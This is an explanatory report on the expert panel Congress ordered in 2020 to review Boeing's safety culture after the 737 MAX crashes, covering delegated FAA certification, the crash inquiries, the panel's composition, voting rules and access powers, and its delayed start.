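# The expert review of Boeing's safety culture ordered by Congress, and whether AI developers could face one

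## Delegated aircraft certification and the 737 MAX crashes, to 2020

In December 2020 the US Congress ordered a panel of experts to examine the safety culture of Boeing, the country's largest aircraft manufacturer. Two of the company's new 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The review was required by section 103 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, and the panel's 24 members met from March 2023 to February 2024. They studied how Boeing treats safety in its daily work and whether it was fit to keep certifying its own aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator. They did not investigate the crashes or test any aircraft. The review also offers a precedent for considering whether a government could order something similar at a company that trains the most capable AI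 models.

### How a manufacturer certifies its own aircraft

An airliner needs three kinds of FAA approval before it can carry passengers: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. The FAA does not have the staff to do all this work itself. In *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, Elias (2021) counted about 1,350 people in the agency's certification branch, which oversees some 1,600 manufacturers. The Seattle office mainly responsible for overseeing Boeing's airliner business had about 40.

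The FAA therefore delegates certification work. Its predecessors relied on private individuals for inspections and tests as early as the 1920s, and from the 1940s they appointed engineers employed by the manufacturers. In 2005 the FAA created the present scheme, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which allows a company to do a broad range of certification work on its behalf. Boeing received its ODA in 2009.

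The company with the authorization is the ODA holder. The employees who do the delegated work make up its ODA unit and are called unit members. (While Boeing was certifying the 737 MAX, the FAA called them authorized representatives.) For every safety rule, the manufacturer has to show that its design complies, and someone acting for the FAA has to find that it does. The unit member makes that finding. For example, one Boeing engineer might submit a stress calculation for a wing part, and another would check it and accept it for the government.

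According to the panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a unit member who performs a delegated function is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. The company must give unit members enough authority to do the work and prevent conflicting duties or other interference from affecting it. But the company also pays their salaries, and in 2024 the panel was still criticizing the opportunities for retaliation this creates.

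There is a serious case for delegation. A manufacturer's engineers know its products better than a visiting official can, aviation authorities in other countries delegate too, and the FAA argues that handing over routine tasks frees its own specialists for whatever is new or critical to safety. The FAA can also withdraw a delegation at any time and reverse a decision it thinks wrong. But the scale of delegation makes oversight difficult. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of an 18-month investigation. Because the FAA sees so little of the work at first hand, it depends heavily on what unit members choose to tell it, and on whether their employer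 makes it easy for them to tell it.

### Safety culture and safety management systems

Safety culture means the shared values and habits that determine how an organization treats safety in practice. The panel took its model from James Reason, a scholar of organizational accidents, who divided safety culture into five components in a 1997 book. Boeing had adopted the same five components.

- In a reporting culture, people report errors and near misses, including their own. A mechanic who has lost a wrench inside a wing tells the supervisor before anyone closes the panel.
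- In a just culture, people trust that an honest mistake will not bring punishment and that recklessness will. An inspector who misreads a gauge and admits it gets more training, while one who signs for an inspection that never took place faces discipline.
- In a flexible culture, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem at hand, whatever their rank. When an odd reading turns up during a test flight, the program director lets the test pilot decide whether to stop.
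- In a learning culture, the organization draws the right conclusions from its reports and changes something. After the third complaint about the same badly fitting bracket, engineers redesign the tool that positions it.
- In an informed culture, the people in charge know the current hazards, human as well as technical. The executive who sets the monthly production rate has first seen the figures for overtime and unfinished work.

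The components depend on one another. Employees who expect punishment do not report, and managers who receive no reports are not informed. Reason thought an organization could build such a culture deliberately, though slowly, and wrote that it is "not something that springs up ready-made from a near death experience".

A safety management system (SMS) is a formal, company-wide process for finding hazards, controlling the risks and checking that the controls work. Aviation regulators divide it into four components. Safety policy is senior management's written commitment to safety, with named people answerable for it. Safety risk management involves identifying hazards, estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be, and choosing controls. Safety assurance uses audits and operating data to check later that the controls do what their designers expected. Safety promotion covers training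 and communication.

A company can have a formal safety system without a good safety culture. The safety manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warns that an organization that meets every formal requirement but lacks a positive safety culture "is likely to underperform". An inspector can easily check written procedures, but will find it much harder to establish whether engineers believe they can safely raise concerns.

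### A promised safety system and a push for more delegation

In 2009, the FAA asked manufacturers whether it should require formal safety management systems. Boeing endorsed the principles but replied that it expected the benefits to its own safety and compliance to be small and would prefer voluntary adoption. The FAA panel's report reproduces the exchange.

By 2015 the FAA had 13 open enforcement investigations against Boeing. Most concerned failures to correct known problems, prevent them from recurring, or report them promptly to the agency. The problems ranged from millions of wrongly shaped fasteners to tools that workers had left inside aircraft. Under a settlement that took effect on January 1, 2016, Boeing paid $12 million, could owe up to $24 million more over five years, and pledged to implement a safety management system throughout its airliner business. The FAA had also found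 Boeing employees in the ODA representing the company's interests when they should have represented the agency's, so the settlement barred the ODA's two most senior people from advocating for the company.

The pledge mattered because no rule required manufacturers to have a safety management system. The FAA's 2015 regulation on such systems applied only to certain air operators. The agency did not accept the system in Boeing's airliner division until 2020, after both crashes. The House committee noted a June 2019 press report that Boeing had missed some of its obligations under the settlement and that the FAA had not imposed the further penalties.

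Meanwhile, Congress was pressing for more delegation. After a 2012 law, the FAA extended the ODA program to noise and emissions certification, among other things. Employee unions warned that the agency lacked the resources to supervise the expansion, and in 2015 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to determine how many staff it needed for that supervision. Congress went further in the FAA's 2018 reauthorization. According to Elias, it directed the agency to streamline certification and reduce delays, in part by making full use of its powers to delegate, and to set performance objectives and metrics. The FAA had already certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, so this law cannot explain any flaw in the plane, but it does show that legislators favored more delegation just before the crashes. In 2020 Congress repealed two of the law's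 main provisions on the subject.

### The two crashes

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing developed it to compete with the Airbus A320neo and gave it larger engines, which sat farther forward and affected the aircraft's stability in certain flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

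The aircraft has two of these angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor gave a false high reading and the pilots trimmed the nose back up, the software reset after five seconds and pushed the nose down again. This repeated for as long as the reading stayed high.

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a 737 MAX of the airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS activated. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized what was happening and told the crew to throw two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer control. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain logged the warnings but did not mention the switches. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and 13 minutes after takeoff the aircraft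 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA ordered airlines to adopt a procedure for handling repeated nose-down commands. In an analysis finished in late November 2018, the agency estimated that without a software change the design would cause about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. It judged that the new procedure would contain the risk until July 2019. Boeing agreed with the assessment and began rewriting MCAS.

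Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Almost immediately, the left sensor indicated that the nose was about 75 degrees up, while the right sensor showed the few degrees of a normal climb. MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed after six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did on March 13. US flights resumed only after the agency approved new software and pilot training in November 2020.

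Some commentators blamed the airlines. The House committee acknowledged allegations of poor maintenance at both, and Lion Air had a poor safety record. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and in each crash a single faulty sensor was enough to set off the software.

### What the inquiries found

At least half a dozen official bodies examined the aircraft and its certification. They agreed on much of the history but less on its implications. The House investigation went deepest into Boeing's internal records, drawing on an estimated 600,000 pages from the company, the FAA and others. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report in often accusatory language, and the documents it cites are more useful than its characterizations.

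In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign of MCAS that gave it more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. In September 2016 the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. According to the Inspector General, the FAA first received a full account of how MCAS worked in January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash.

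The committee also described a "culture of concealment". Minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting record a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic. Boeing did not disclose this result. It also delivered aircraft knowing that, on most of them, the alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work. In January 2021, Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The agreement included a penalty of $243.6 million and further sums for airlines and victims' families.

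Unit members were involved at several points in this history, and usually they knew something that they did not tell the FAA. One concurred with the 2013 plan, and four knew of the 10-second test. In 2015 a unit member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 a unit member questioned how pilots would cope if it activated repeatedly. These faults later brought down both aircraft. Colleagues did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the unit member did not take them to the FAA. The House committee conceded that some of these failures to tell the FAA broke no regulation, since unit members often had no duty to pass such information on.

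An internal presentation from June 2012 gives an idea of how Boeing staff regarded the role of the company's unit members, who were supposed to represent the FAA. It concerned a modern crew-alerting system, which Boeing hoped to avoid installing on the 737 MAX because of the cost and the extra pilot training. The plan for obtaining an exemption called for "buy-in" from the unit members. The FAA granted the exemption.

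The best evidence on pressure in the ODA comes from Boeing's own survey of the unit's members. The company ran it in November 2016, at the height of certification work on the 737 MAX, after FAA staff had come across signs of undue pressure on members. More than 520 of them took part, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee.

| Boeing's internal survey, November 2016 | Share |
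|---|---|
| Respondents who perceived undue pressure | 39% |
| Of those, the share who had met it more than once | 80% |
| Respondents worried about consequences if they reported it | 29% |

Respondents named heavy workloads, schedule pressure and confusion over their dual role among the causes. The answers measure perception and do not show that any particular finding was wrong. Even so, 39 percent of 520 is about 200 people who felt pressured while making safety findings for the government. When asked about the figure at a hearing in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97 percent understood the process for reporting undue pressure. The two figures are compatible, because employees can know how to report pressure and still work in a culture that makes them afraid to do so.

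Later checks had the same weakness. In 2018 and 2019 Boeing's ODA completed seven internal audits and recorded no violation of the rules on undue pressure, although one noted that staff lacked confidence that the reporting process would protect them. But in November 2018 the FAA opened a formal compliance action over five specific allegations of interference, conflicting duties and pressure. It wrote to Boeing about further possible ODA violations in June 2019 and March 2020, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) urged the FAA to pursue both investigations vigorously.

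In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff from February 2020, 49 percent of respondents did not believe the agency would address safety concerns, and 56 percent of those in the certification branch thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. The House committee documented FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favor, in one case on the 737 MAX and in another on the 787.

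A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation was less critical of the system. It reported in January 2020 that delegation was an appropriate and effective tool, and that certifying the 737 MAX as an entirely new design would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called the second conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new design would have had to meet many later safety rules. An international group of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, was less satisfied with the existing process and asked for every design change to be assessed for its effect on the whole aircraft. Both reviews came close to the House committee's position on unit members. The special committee wanted them to be completely independent when acting for the FAA, and Elias records that the international group called for a review to make sure they faced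 no undue pressure and could speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

### From the aircraft to the company

Engineers had repaired MCAS by November 2020, but the repair did not explain why the fault had gone uncorrected for years after people inside Boeing identified it. The regulations did not explain much either. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with them, and the Inspector General later concluded that they had followed the established process. The House committee argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, compliance was a poor measure of safety. The criminal case complicates the defense of compliance, since it concerned deception. But much of what went wrong depended on what people felt able to say and how managers responded.

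A second example comes from the factory that assembled the 737 MAX. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, wrote to the head of the 737 program that he was hesitant about putting his own family on a Boeing airplane. He described exhausted workers and slipping quality, and recommended halting production. Boeing kept raising output and did not slow the line until April 2019. Neither Pierson nor the committee had evidence that a production defect had contributed to either crash, so his account does not explain the crashes. But it is good evidence that Boeing, in Reason's terms, had a report and did not learn from it.

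The pattern also extended to other Boeing aircraft, which a review confined to the 737 MAX would have missed. Regulators grounded the 787 in 2013 after battery fires, and accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had missed the worst effects of such a fire. The 2015 settlement covered several aircraft programs. In 2019 the US Air Force twice stopped accepting Boeing tankers because workers had left debris inside them, one of the faults the settlement was meant to end.

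The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its findings in September 2020, and its chair, Peter DeFazio, spoke of "the broken safety culture at Boeing" in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Within two weeks, he and three colleagues introduced a bill, which the committee approved by voice vote. Democrats had started from their staff's investigation and Republicans from the expert reviews. The committee's report on the bill, *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act* (2020), lists robust safety cultures at manufacturers and at the FAA among the bill's purposes. The bill would have fined anyone at an ODA holder who harassed or threatened a unit member. It also proposed an independent panel to review Boeing's ODA, its safety culture and its ability to do the FAA's work, an idea that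 became section 103.

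## What the 2020 law ordered

### How two bills became one law

The House passed DeFazio's bill by voice vote on November 17, 2020. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record (2020), DeFazio described the bill's main provisions, from FAA vetting of unit members to fines for manufacturers that hide systems like MCAS, but did not mention the expert panel. Sam Graves of Missouri, the senior Republican on the committee, said the bill would improve a system that experts saw no need to dismantle.

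The Senate had started earlier but moved more slowly. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of its Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced a certification bill in June. The committee planned to vote on it in mid-September but took it off the agenda after members could not agree on amendments, according to the Eno Center for Transportation (2020), a policy research group. The committee approved a revised version on November 18, the day after the House vote. Its announcement, *Commerce Committee Advances Bipartisan Cantwell-Wicker Aircraft Safety Reform Bill*, emphasized direct FAA oversight of manufacturers' safety employees, fuller disclosure, and analysis of the whole aircraft even when the design derives from an older one. The bill did not advance further on its own, according to LegiScan's entry for the *Aircraft Safety and Certification Reform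 Act of 2020* (2020).

Instead, Congress put a combined text into its year-end spending package, which President Donald Trump signed on December 27, 2020. Section 103 follows section 3 of the House bill almost clause by clause. The two chambers made the changes in the five weeks after the House vote, while agreeing on a common text, and the published versions do not show which side asked for each one. Several of the changes affected what the panel could do.

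The rest of the Act kept delegation but tightened it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*. It required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems with confidential employee reporting, and to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems or face fines of up to $1 million. The FAA had to approve unit members itself, assign safety advisors to them, and check the assumptions about how people would respond to critical design features before delegating work on those features. The House had wanted to fine any employee who interfered with a unit member, but the final penalty applies only to supervisors, according to a section-by-section summary from Senator Cantwell's office, *Aircraft Certification, Safety and, Accountability*. Congress also extended whistleblower protection to people working for manufacturers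 and their suppliers, set cooling-off periods for staff moving between the FAA and industry, and authorized $27 million a year for three years to hire and keep certification experts. Congress told a separate panel, created under the 2018 law, to study a sample of ODA holders and other regulated industries for ways to prevent undue pressure. It also urged the FAA to collect any deferred penalties Boeing owed under the 2015 settlement.

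### What the panel had to review

In section 103, Congress gave the FAA Administrator until January 26, 2021, 30 days, to convene the panel, but set no penalty for missing the deadline. The panel did not meet until March 2023. The House bill had required a report within 270 days of the panel's establishment, while the final text counts the 270 days from the panel's first meeting. The change kept a slow start from cutting into the panel's working time, but it also took some of the pressure off the FAA to begin promptly.

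The review covered "each holder" of an ODA for the design and production of transport airplanes. Section 103 does not name Boeing, but Boeing was the only company it covered. The U.S. Congress's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) defines a transport airplane as one designed for airline use with 30 or more passenger seats, or a cargo version of such an airplane. The FAA's transport category is much wider. Elias explains that it begins at 20 seats or a takeoff weight of 19,000 pounds, so it includes large business jets. Congress's narrower definition excluded the companies that make those jets. Airbus was not covered either, because it designs its airliners in Europe, under the European regulator.

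The summary from Senator Cantwell's office openly describes a review of "The Boeing Company's ODA, safety culture, and capability", and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure used the same words in its report on the bill. Congress also named Boeing elsewhere in the Act. Section 127 requires Boeing and FAA employees who had worked on certifying MCAS to disclose this work before joining a new research center.

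The panel had to review three matters, and the FAA could add more.

- **Processes and culture.** The panel had to judge how far the company's safety management processes "promote or foster" the kind of safety culture set out in the *Safety Management Manual* of the International Civil Aviation Organization.
- **Commitment to safety.** It had to judge whether the company's measures were effective in making the employees and contractors who support the ODA put safety above all other priorities.
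- **Fitness for delegated work.** It had to judge whether the company was capable of making reasonable decisions about delegated functions, given its organizational structure, its safety culture and the requirements on its officers and employees.
- **Anything else in the public interest.** The Administrator could add any other matter whose review would serve aviation safety. Section 103 gave the panel no such power to widen its own brief.

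The law did not require the panel to decide who was to blame for the crashes or to find a broken regulation. The question about fitness for delegated work is the most unusual. A regulator would normally check whether an ODA holder has qualified staff and follows its approved procedures, but here Congress treated the company's culture as evidence of whether it should hold a government power.

The bill the House passed would have had reviewers assess how far the company "has implemented a safety culture", which meant judging the culture itself. The final Act had them assess whether the company's processes promote one. Reviewers can learn more about that from manuals and training records, and a company with good procedures but frightened engineers would do better on it. The change mattered less than it might have, because the panel still had to consider safety culture when it judged Boeing's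 fitness for delegated work.

Congress gave the panel an outside standard by naming the international manual (document 9859), so its members did not have to invent one. But the manual is guidance for regulators and companies, and section 103 refers only to its principles, which leave wide room for judgment about whether a company follows them. Section 102 ordered the FAA to write the first rule requiring manufacturers to have a safety management system, and gave manufacturers up to four years to comply. Congress was therefore asking the panel to hold Boeing to principles that did not yet legally bind it.

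The House bill would also have required the FAA to review, at least once every seven years, the capability of every company with an ODA for designing aircraft, engines, propellers or equipment, taking its safety culture into account. The review would have included how well people across the organization followed the ODA procedures and whether the voluntary reporting system worked. The final Act has no such requirement. Section 103 ordered a single review of safety culture, covering only Boeing.

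### Who could sit on the panel

Congress specified what type of member would fill each of the panel's 24 seats. The House bill had 22 seats, and the final text added one for a union representing people who design airliners and one for a lawyer who understands the duties of an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) holder.

| Group | Seats |
|---|---|
| FAA employees | 5 |
| Unions of FAA engineers and safety inspectors | 2 |
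| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | 2 |
| Airline pilots' unions | 2 |
| Unions of workers who assemble and design airliners | 2 |
| Airline employees who run safety management systems | 4 |
| Other companies with an ODA | 4 |
| Independent aerospace engineers | 2 |
| Lawyer | 1 |

Most panel members would come from organizations with some stake in the result, although the House committee and Senator Cantwell's office both called the panel independent.

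Seven seats had a connection to the FAA, whose own oversight of Boeing was in question. Five were for FAA employees, who would be making recommendations to the head of their own agency. Congress limited one conflict of interest by allowing only one of the three members from the FAA's certification service to come from the oversight of airliner manufacturers. The other two needed experience overseeing other companies. The two union seats were for FAA unions, which had warned for years that the agency lacked the staff to supervise delegation and had less reason to defend its managers.

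The four airline members knew from daily work what a functioning safety management system looks like, because US airlines were already required to have one. But airlines also buy Boeing's aircraft and depend on the company for parts and deliveries, and section 103 did not exclude Boeing's customers from the panel.

The four members from other ODA holders knew from experience how delegation works. Their employers also had their own delegated authority to protect, because a recommendation that tightened the whole ODA program would affect them too. Congress asked the FAA to prefer companies that make smaller aircraft, engines, propellers or equipment. This kept Boeing's very few direct competitors away from its records, but it also made room for firms that might sell parts to Boeing.

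Because the review covered only Boeing, the seats for assembly and design workers would in practice go to Boeing's own unions. Their representatives could tell the panel things no outsider would know to ask about. The design seat was especially useful because engineers of this kind do the delegated work. But the unions might be too protective of Boeing, because their members' jobs depend on it, or too hostile to its managers, because they bargain with the company over pay and conditions.

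The law did not require even the two independent engineers to be independent of Boeing. They needed a degree in aerospace engineering or a related field and 20 years of applied experience, and they could not have been political appointees at the FAA. A retired Boeing engineer could have qualified. The law barred only the lawyer from having worked for the company under review, or provided legal services to it, in the previous ten years.

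For everyone else, Congress relied on disclosure. Members had to tell the Administrator about any financial interest that they, a spouse or a dependent held in a company that makes airliners, their engines or their major parts. This included debts, paid employment and stock options, but not shares held through an index fund. A member with such an interest could still serve. The House bill would have required the FAA to post the disclosures online without names, but the final Act dropped that requirement, so the public had no right under section 103 to see them, even without names.

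The practical defense of these arrangements is that in a country with one manufacturer of large airliners, most people who understand the work have worked for that manufacturer, regulated it, supplied it or flown its aircraft. A panel without any of them would have looked more impartial, but Boeing could have misled it more easily. Congress divided the seats among different interests so that no group could control the findings. The airlines and other ODA holders together had eight seats, the FAA and its unions seven, and all the unions combined six.

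### How the votes worked

Three decisions needed votes, and Congress set a different threshold for each.

| Decision | Votes needed | Share of 24 members | Members who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a power of access | 13 | 54% | 12 |
| Include a finding | 10 | 42% | 15 |
| Include a recommendation | 18 | 75% | 7 |

A finding needed the support of only ten members, less than half the panel, so it could appear in the report even if the other 14 opposed it. In principle, two contradictory findings could both appear. The low threshold made it very hard to suppress bad news. Blocking a finding took 15 votes, and the members from the FAA, its unions, the airlines and the other ODA holders had exactly 15 between them. If any one of them had joined the remaining nine members, the finding would have gone into the report.

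Seven members could block a recommendation. The FAA and its unions had seven seats, and the airlines and other ODA holders had eight. Either group could have blocked any recommendation if its members voted together, so a proposal to suspend Boeing's ODA would have needed support from both. A recommendation that passed would be hard to dismiss as the view of one faction. The drawback was that the panel might agree that something was wrong but be unable to recommend a remedy.

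Both thresholds are fixed numbers, so an absent member or an empty seat had the same effect as a vote against. The House bill, which gave the panel 22 seats, already used 10 and 18, and the numbers stayed the same when two more seats were added. Eighteen votes are 82 percent of 22 seats but 75 percent of 24, so the extra seats made recommendations somewhat easier to pass.

A single member could not block a finding. But the panel had to attach the dissenting views of any member or group to its report, and the FAA had to publish both.

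### Access and secrecy

With 13 votes, the panel could enter Boeing's premises, inspect records held by Boeing or the FAA, and interview employees of either. It had a right to unredacted records, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", as long as they were directly necessary for its work. The House bill would also have let the panel enter Boeing's buildings and inspect files there, but it gave an express right to unredacted records only for those from the FAA. Extending that right to Boeing's records probably helped the panel more than any other change made after the House vote.

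Elias calls these "limited authorities", with some justification. Section 103 contains no subpoena power, no provision for testimony under oath and no penalty for refusing to cooperate. The panel's leverage came from the FAA, which could take away the ODA of a company that refused. The right to interview people covers only employees, so the panel would have needed the cooperation of contractors who support the ODA, whom it had to review, and of former employees, who are often the most willing to talk. A majority of the 24 members had to consider each interview, site visit or document review necessary and appropriate, so 12 could have blocked a step that the other 12 wanted, even though publishing a finding took fewer votes.

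Congress required every panel member from outside the federal government to sign an agreement never to disclose non-public information obtained through the panel's powers of access, unless the law required disclosure. Federal employees did not sign, because a criminal statute already forbids them to reveal trade secrets. Boeing could mark records as proprietary, but if the panel and the company disagreed about whether information was confidential, an FAA employee who was not a political appointee would decide whether to withhold it from the public. The House version would have given that decision to the agency's deputy chief counsel. Both versions left the decision to the FAA, even though the disputed record might describe the agency's own conduct.

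Safety reports that people had submitted voluntarily stayed protected from disclosure under the freedom of information law when the panel read them. This protection is meant to encourage people to keep submitting reports. The U.S. Code makes an exception for information stripped of everything likely to identify the people or entities that submitted it, which is hard to achieve in a report about a single company.

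Section 103 has no separate clause protecting the employees the panel interviewed. The nondisclosure agreements would have stopped outside members from repeating to Boeing what an engineer had told them, and the Act's new whistleblower protections covered employees who gave the government information about safety violations. Neither fully guaranteed that Boeing would not find out who had spoken, which matters because some unit members there had been afraid to report pressure.

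Congress also exempted the panel from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that generally requires groups advising the government to announce their meetings, hold them in public and make their papers available. Without the exemption, the panel would have had to seek permission to close meetings whenever it discussed confidential material, which would have been most of the time. The exemption meant that outsiders could not watch the panel work or check how members had weighed the evidence, so the public would have to judge the review almost entirely by its final report.

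Congress compensated by making the report hard to suppress. The panel had to send it to the FAA and the congressional committees at the same time, and the FAA had to post it on its website, with any dissents, within five days. Section 103 did not give the FAA or Boeing a right to edit the report or to delay publication while they prepared a reply. The panel was dissolved once it submitted the report, so its members had no official role in checking what happened next.

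### What the FAA had to do with the report

The recommendations went to the FAA, even where the problem was at Boeing. Section 103 did not require Boeing to respond to the report or act on it. If the panel wanted Boeing to change something, the FAA would have to require the change or persuade the company to make it.

The FAA did not have to accept any recommendation either. But for each one it rejected, it had to publish a detailed explanation within six months and send it to Congress. If the reason was that the change would not improve aviation safety, the explanation had to say so. For recommendations it accepted, the agency only had to send Congress a progress report within a year, and it did not have to publish the report. The FAA would therefore have faced less immediate scrutiny for accepting every recommendation and doing little than for openly rejecting a bad one.

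Section 121 of the same Act required more of the FAA in responding to recommendations from earlier reviews that followed the two crashes, including those of the Joint Authorities Technical Review and the Inspector General. The FAA had to tell Congress whether it agreed fully, partly or not at all, and supply a plan and schedule for everything it agreed with. Section 103 required no plan or schedule for the panel's recommendations and made no provision for partial agreement.

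The most demanding duty was to tell Congress, in the one-year report, whether the Administrator had concluded that Boeing was "able to safely and reliably perform all delegated functions" in accordance with the law and the FAA's requirements. If he had not, he had to set out what Boeing would have to do before he could reach that conclusion, with a timetable, or describe the status of any continuing investigation. A regulator can usually avoid such a direct question by describing its oversight activities. The report also had to cover the FAA's procedures for closer oversight of Boeing's delegated work on new and derivative airliners, and its efforts to hire more engineers and inspectors, as far as its budget allowed. Congress did not ask for a second report a year later.

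Section 103 also stated that after reviewing the panel's findings, the Administrator "may limit, suspend, or terminate" the ODA, and may make its return conditional on corrective action. No finding, however serious, required the agency to use this power. The provision added little to the FAA's authority, though it looks like the strongest sanction in the section. The agency could already withdraw a delegation at any time, as Congress acknowledged two paragraphs later in a clause preserving the Administrator's authority to take any action on an ODA, including suspending or terminating it. At most, the new wording gave the FAA an express basis for acting on a finding about culture that did not involve a broken regulation.

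## How the panel gathered its evidence, 2021 to February 2024

### A two-year delay

The panel first met on March 1, 2023, 764 days after the deadline of January 26, 2021. Congress had allowed it 270 days to complete its review, but it took 362. Its report came out on February 26, 2024, more than three years after Congress ordered the review.

In October 2021 congressional staff noted that the FAA had taken "internal steps" to prepare but would not convene the panel before 2022. Their note is in the House Transportation Committee's *Three Years After Lion Air 610* (2023), the record of a hearing on how the agency was carrying out the Act. At the hearing, DeFazio complained about the slipping timetable for the whole law, saying "I get pretty tired of this process." Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, said nobody should expect such complicated legislation to take effect overnight.

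Senator Cantwell, by then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the panel specifically two weeks later, at a hearing recorded in the committee's *Implementation of Aviation Safety Reform* (2024). She reminded the FAA Administrator, Steve Dickson, that Congress had wanted the panel within 30 days so that it could give timely advice on whether to limit Boeing's delegated authority. Families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims had written to the FAA asking it to withdraw that authority altogether. In his written testimony, Dickson said the FAA was "standing up" the panel but gave no date and did not explain the delay. The panel's own report does not explain it either.

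Workload probably explains some of the Boeing panel's wait until 2023, but it does not explain all of it. Dickson counted more than 100 requirements in the Act, and the FAA was behind on others too, including the rule on safety management systems and a review of its own certification workforce. But the Act had set the same January 2021 deadline for a different expert review, of the assumptions manufacturers make about how pilots respond, and that group was already meeting regularly by November. Cantwell may have meant that group when she said at the hearing that a panel was meeting.

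The delay let the panel assess reforms that had not existed at the original deadline. Boeing had reorganized its ODA in 2021 and appointed an ombudsperson for unit members in 2022. But Boeing had also kept its delegated authority for two more years without the advice Congress wanted, and some of its most experienced staff had left or retired during the pandemic.

### The members

The FAA named 24 experts to the panel on January 5, 2023, Reuters reported (Shepardson, 2023, *U.S. FAA names experts to review Boeing safety culture after fatal crashes*). The membership may have changed later, because Bloomberg News' *Boeing's Safety Practices to Face Scrutiny From New FAA Panel* (2023) listed Airbus among the organizations represented, but nobody from Airbus appears in the final list. The four seats for other ODA holders went to Bell, Gulfstream and the engine makers GE Aerospace and Pratt & Whitney.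 Keith Morgan of Pratt & Whitney and Michael Bartron of the FAA co-chaired the panel. Jim Phoenix, the manager of the FAA's Boeing certification office, held the seat for an agency employee who oversees airliner manufacturers, so one of the panel's members helped to run the arrangement it was reviewing.

One of the two independent experts was Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer who lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His sister Graziella died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. Cantwell had urged his inclusion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*. He had a personal interest in changing Boeing, but he worked alongside the company's customers, suppliers and unions, who had interests of their own.

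The panel included experts in safety culture. Tracy Dillinger, a psychologist, ran NASA's safety culture surveys and audits and had served on the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Najmedin Meshkati, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, had studied human error and safety culture in aviation, nuclear power and oil drilling for four decades.

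### How the panel read the law

The panel spent its first meetings, at FAA headquarters in Washington, interpreting the wording of section 103 to decide what to look for. Its report sets out those interpretations.

| Words in section 103 | The panel's reading |
|---|---|
| "safety management processes" | The processes in Boeing's SMS; the panel looked at the period from 2009, when Boeing received its ODA, to February 2024 |
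| Employees and contractors who "support" ODA functions | People directly assigned to delegated design and production work |
| "effectiveness" | The degree to which something produces the desired result, a dictionary definition |
| "measures instituted" | Both the actions Boeing took and the measurements it used to judge their results |
| "requirements applicable to officers and employees" | The requirements in a memorandum of understanding between Boeing and the FAA |

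The panel took "measures" to mean both actions and measurements, and this had the largest effect on its work. Had the word meant only actions, Boeing could have satisfied the panel by showing, for example, that it had introduced a training course. The panel also asked Boeing to show how it knew that such a course had changed anything.

The panel used Boeing's own published safety policy to decide what the company's measures should achieve. Boeing could hardly object to that standard, but it could change it, and in August 2023, five months into the review, it replaced "we make safety our top priority" with "safety is our foundation". The panel also used outside standards for both culture and delegated work. For culture, it used the international manual named in the Act, Reason's five components, and material from the FAA and NASA. For delegated work, it used the FAA's rules for ODA holders,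 which cover staffing, approved procedures, and interference with unit members. An outsider can check most of those rules more easily than a company's culture.
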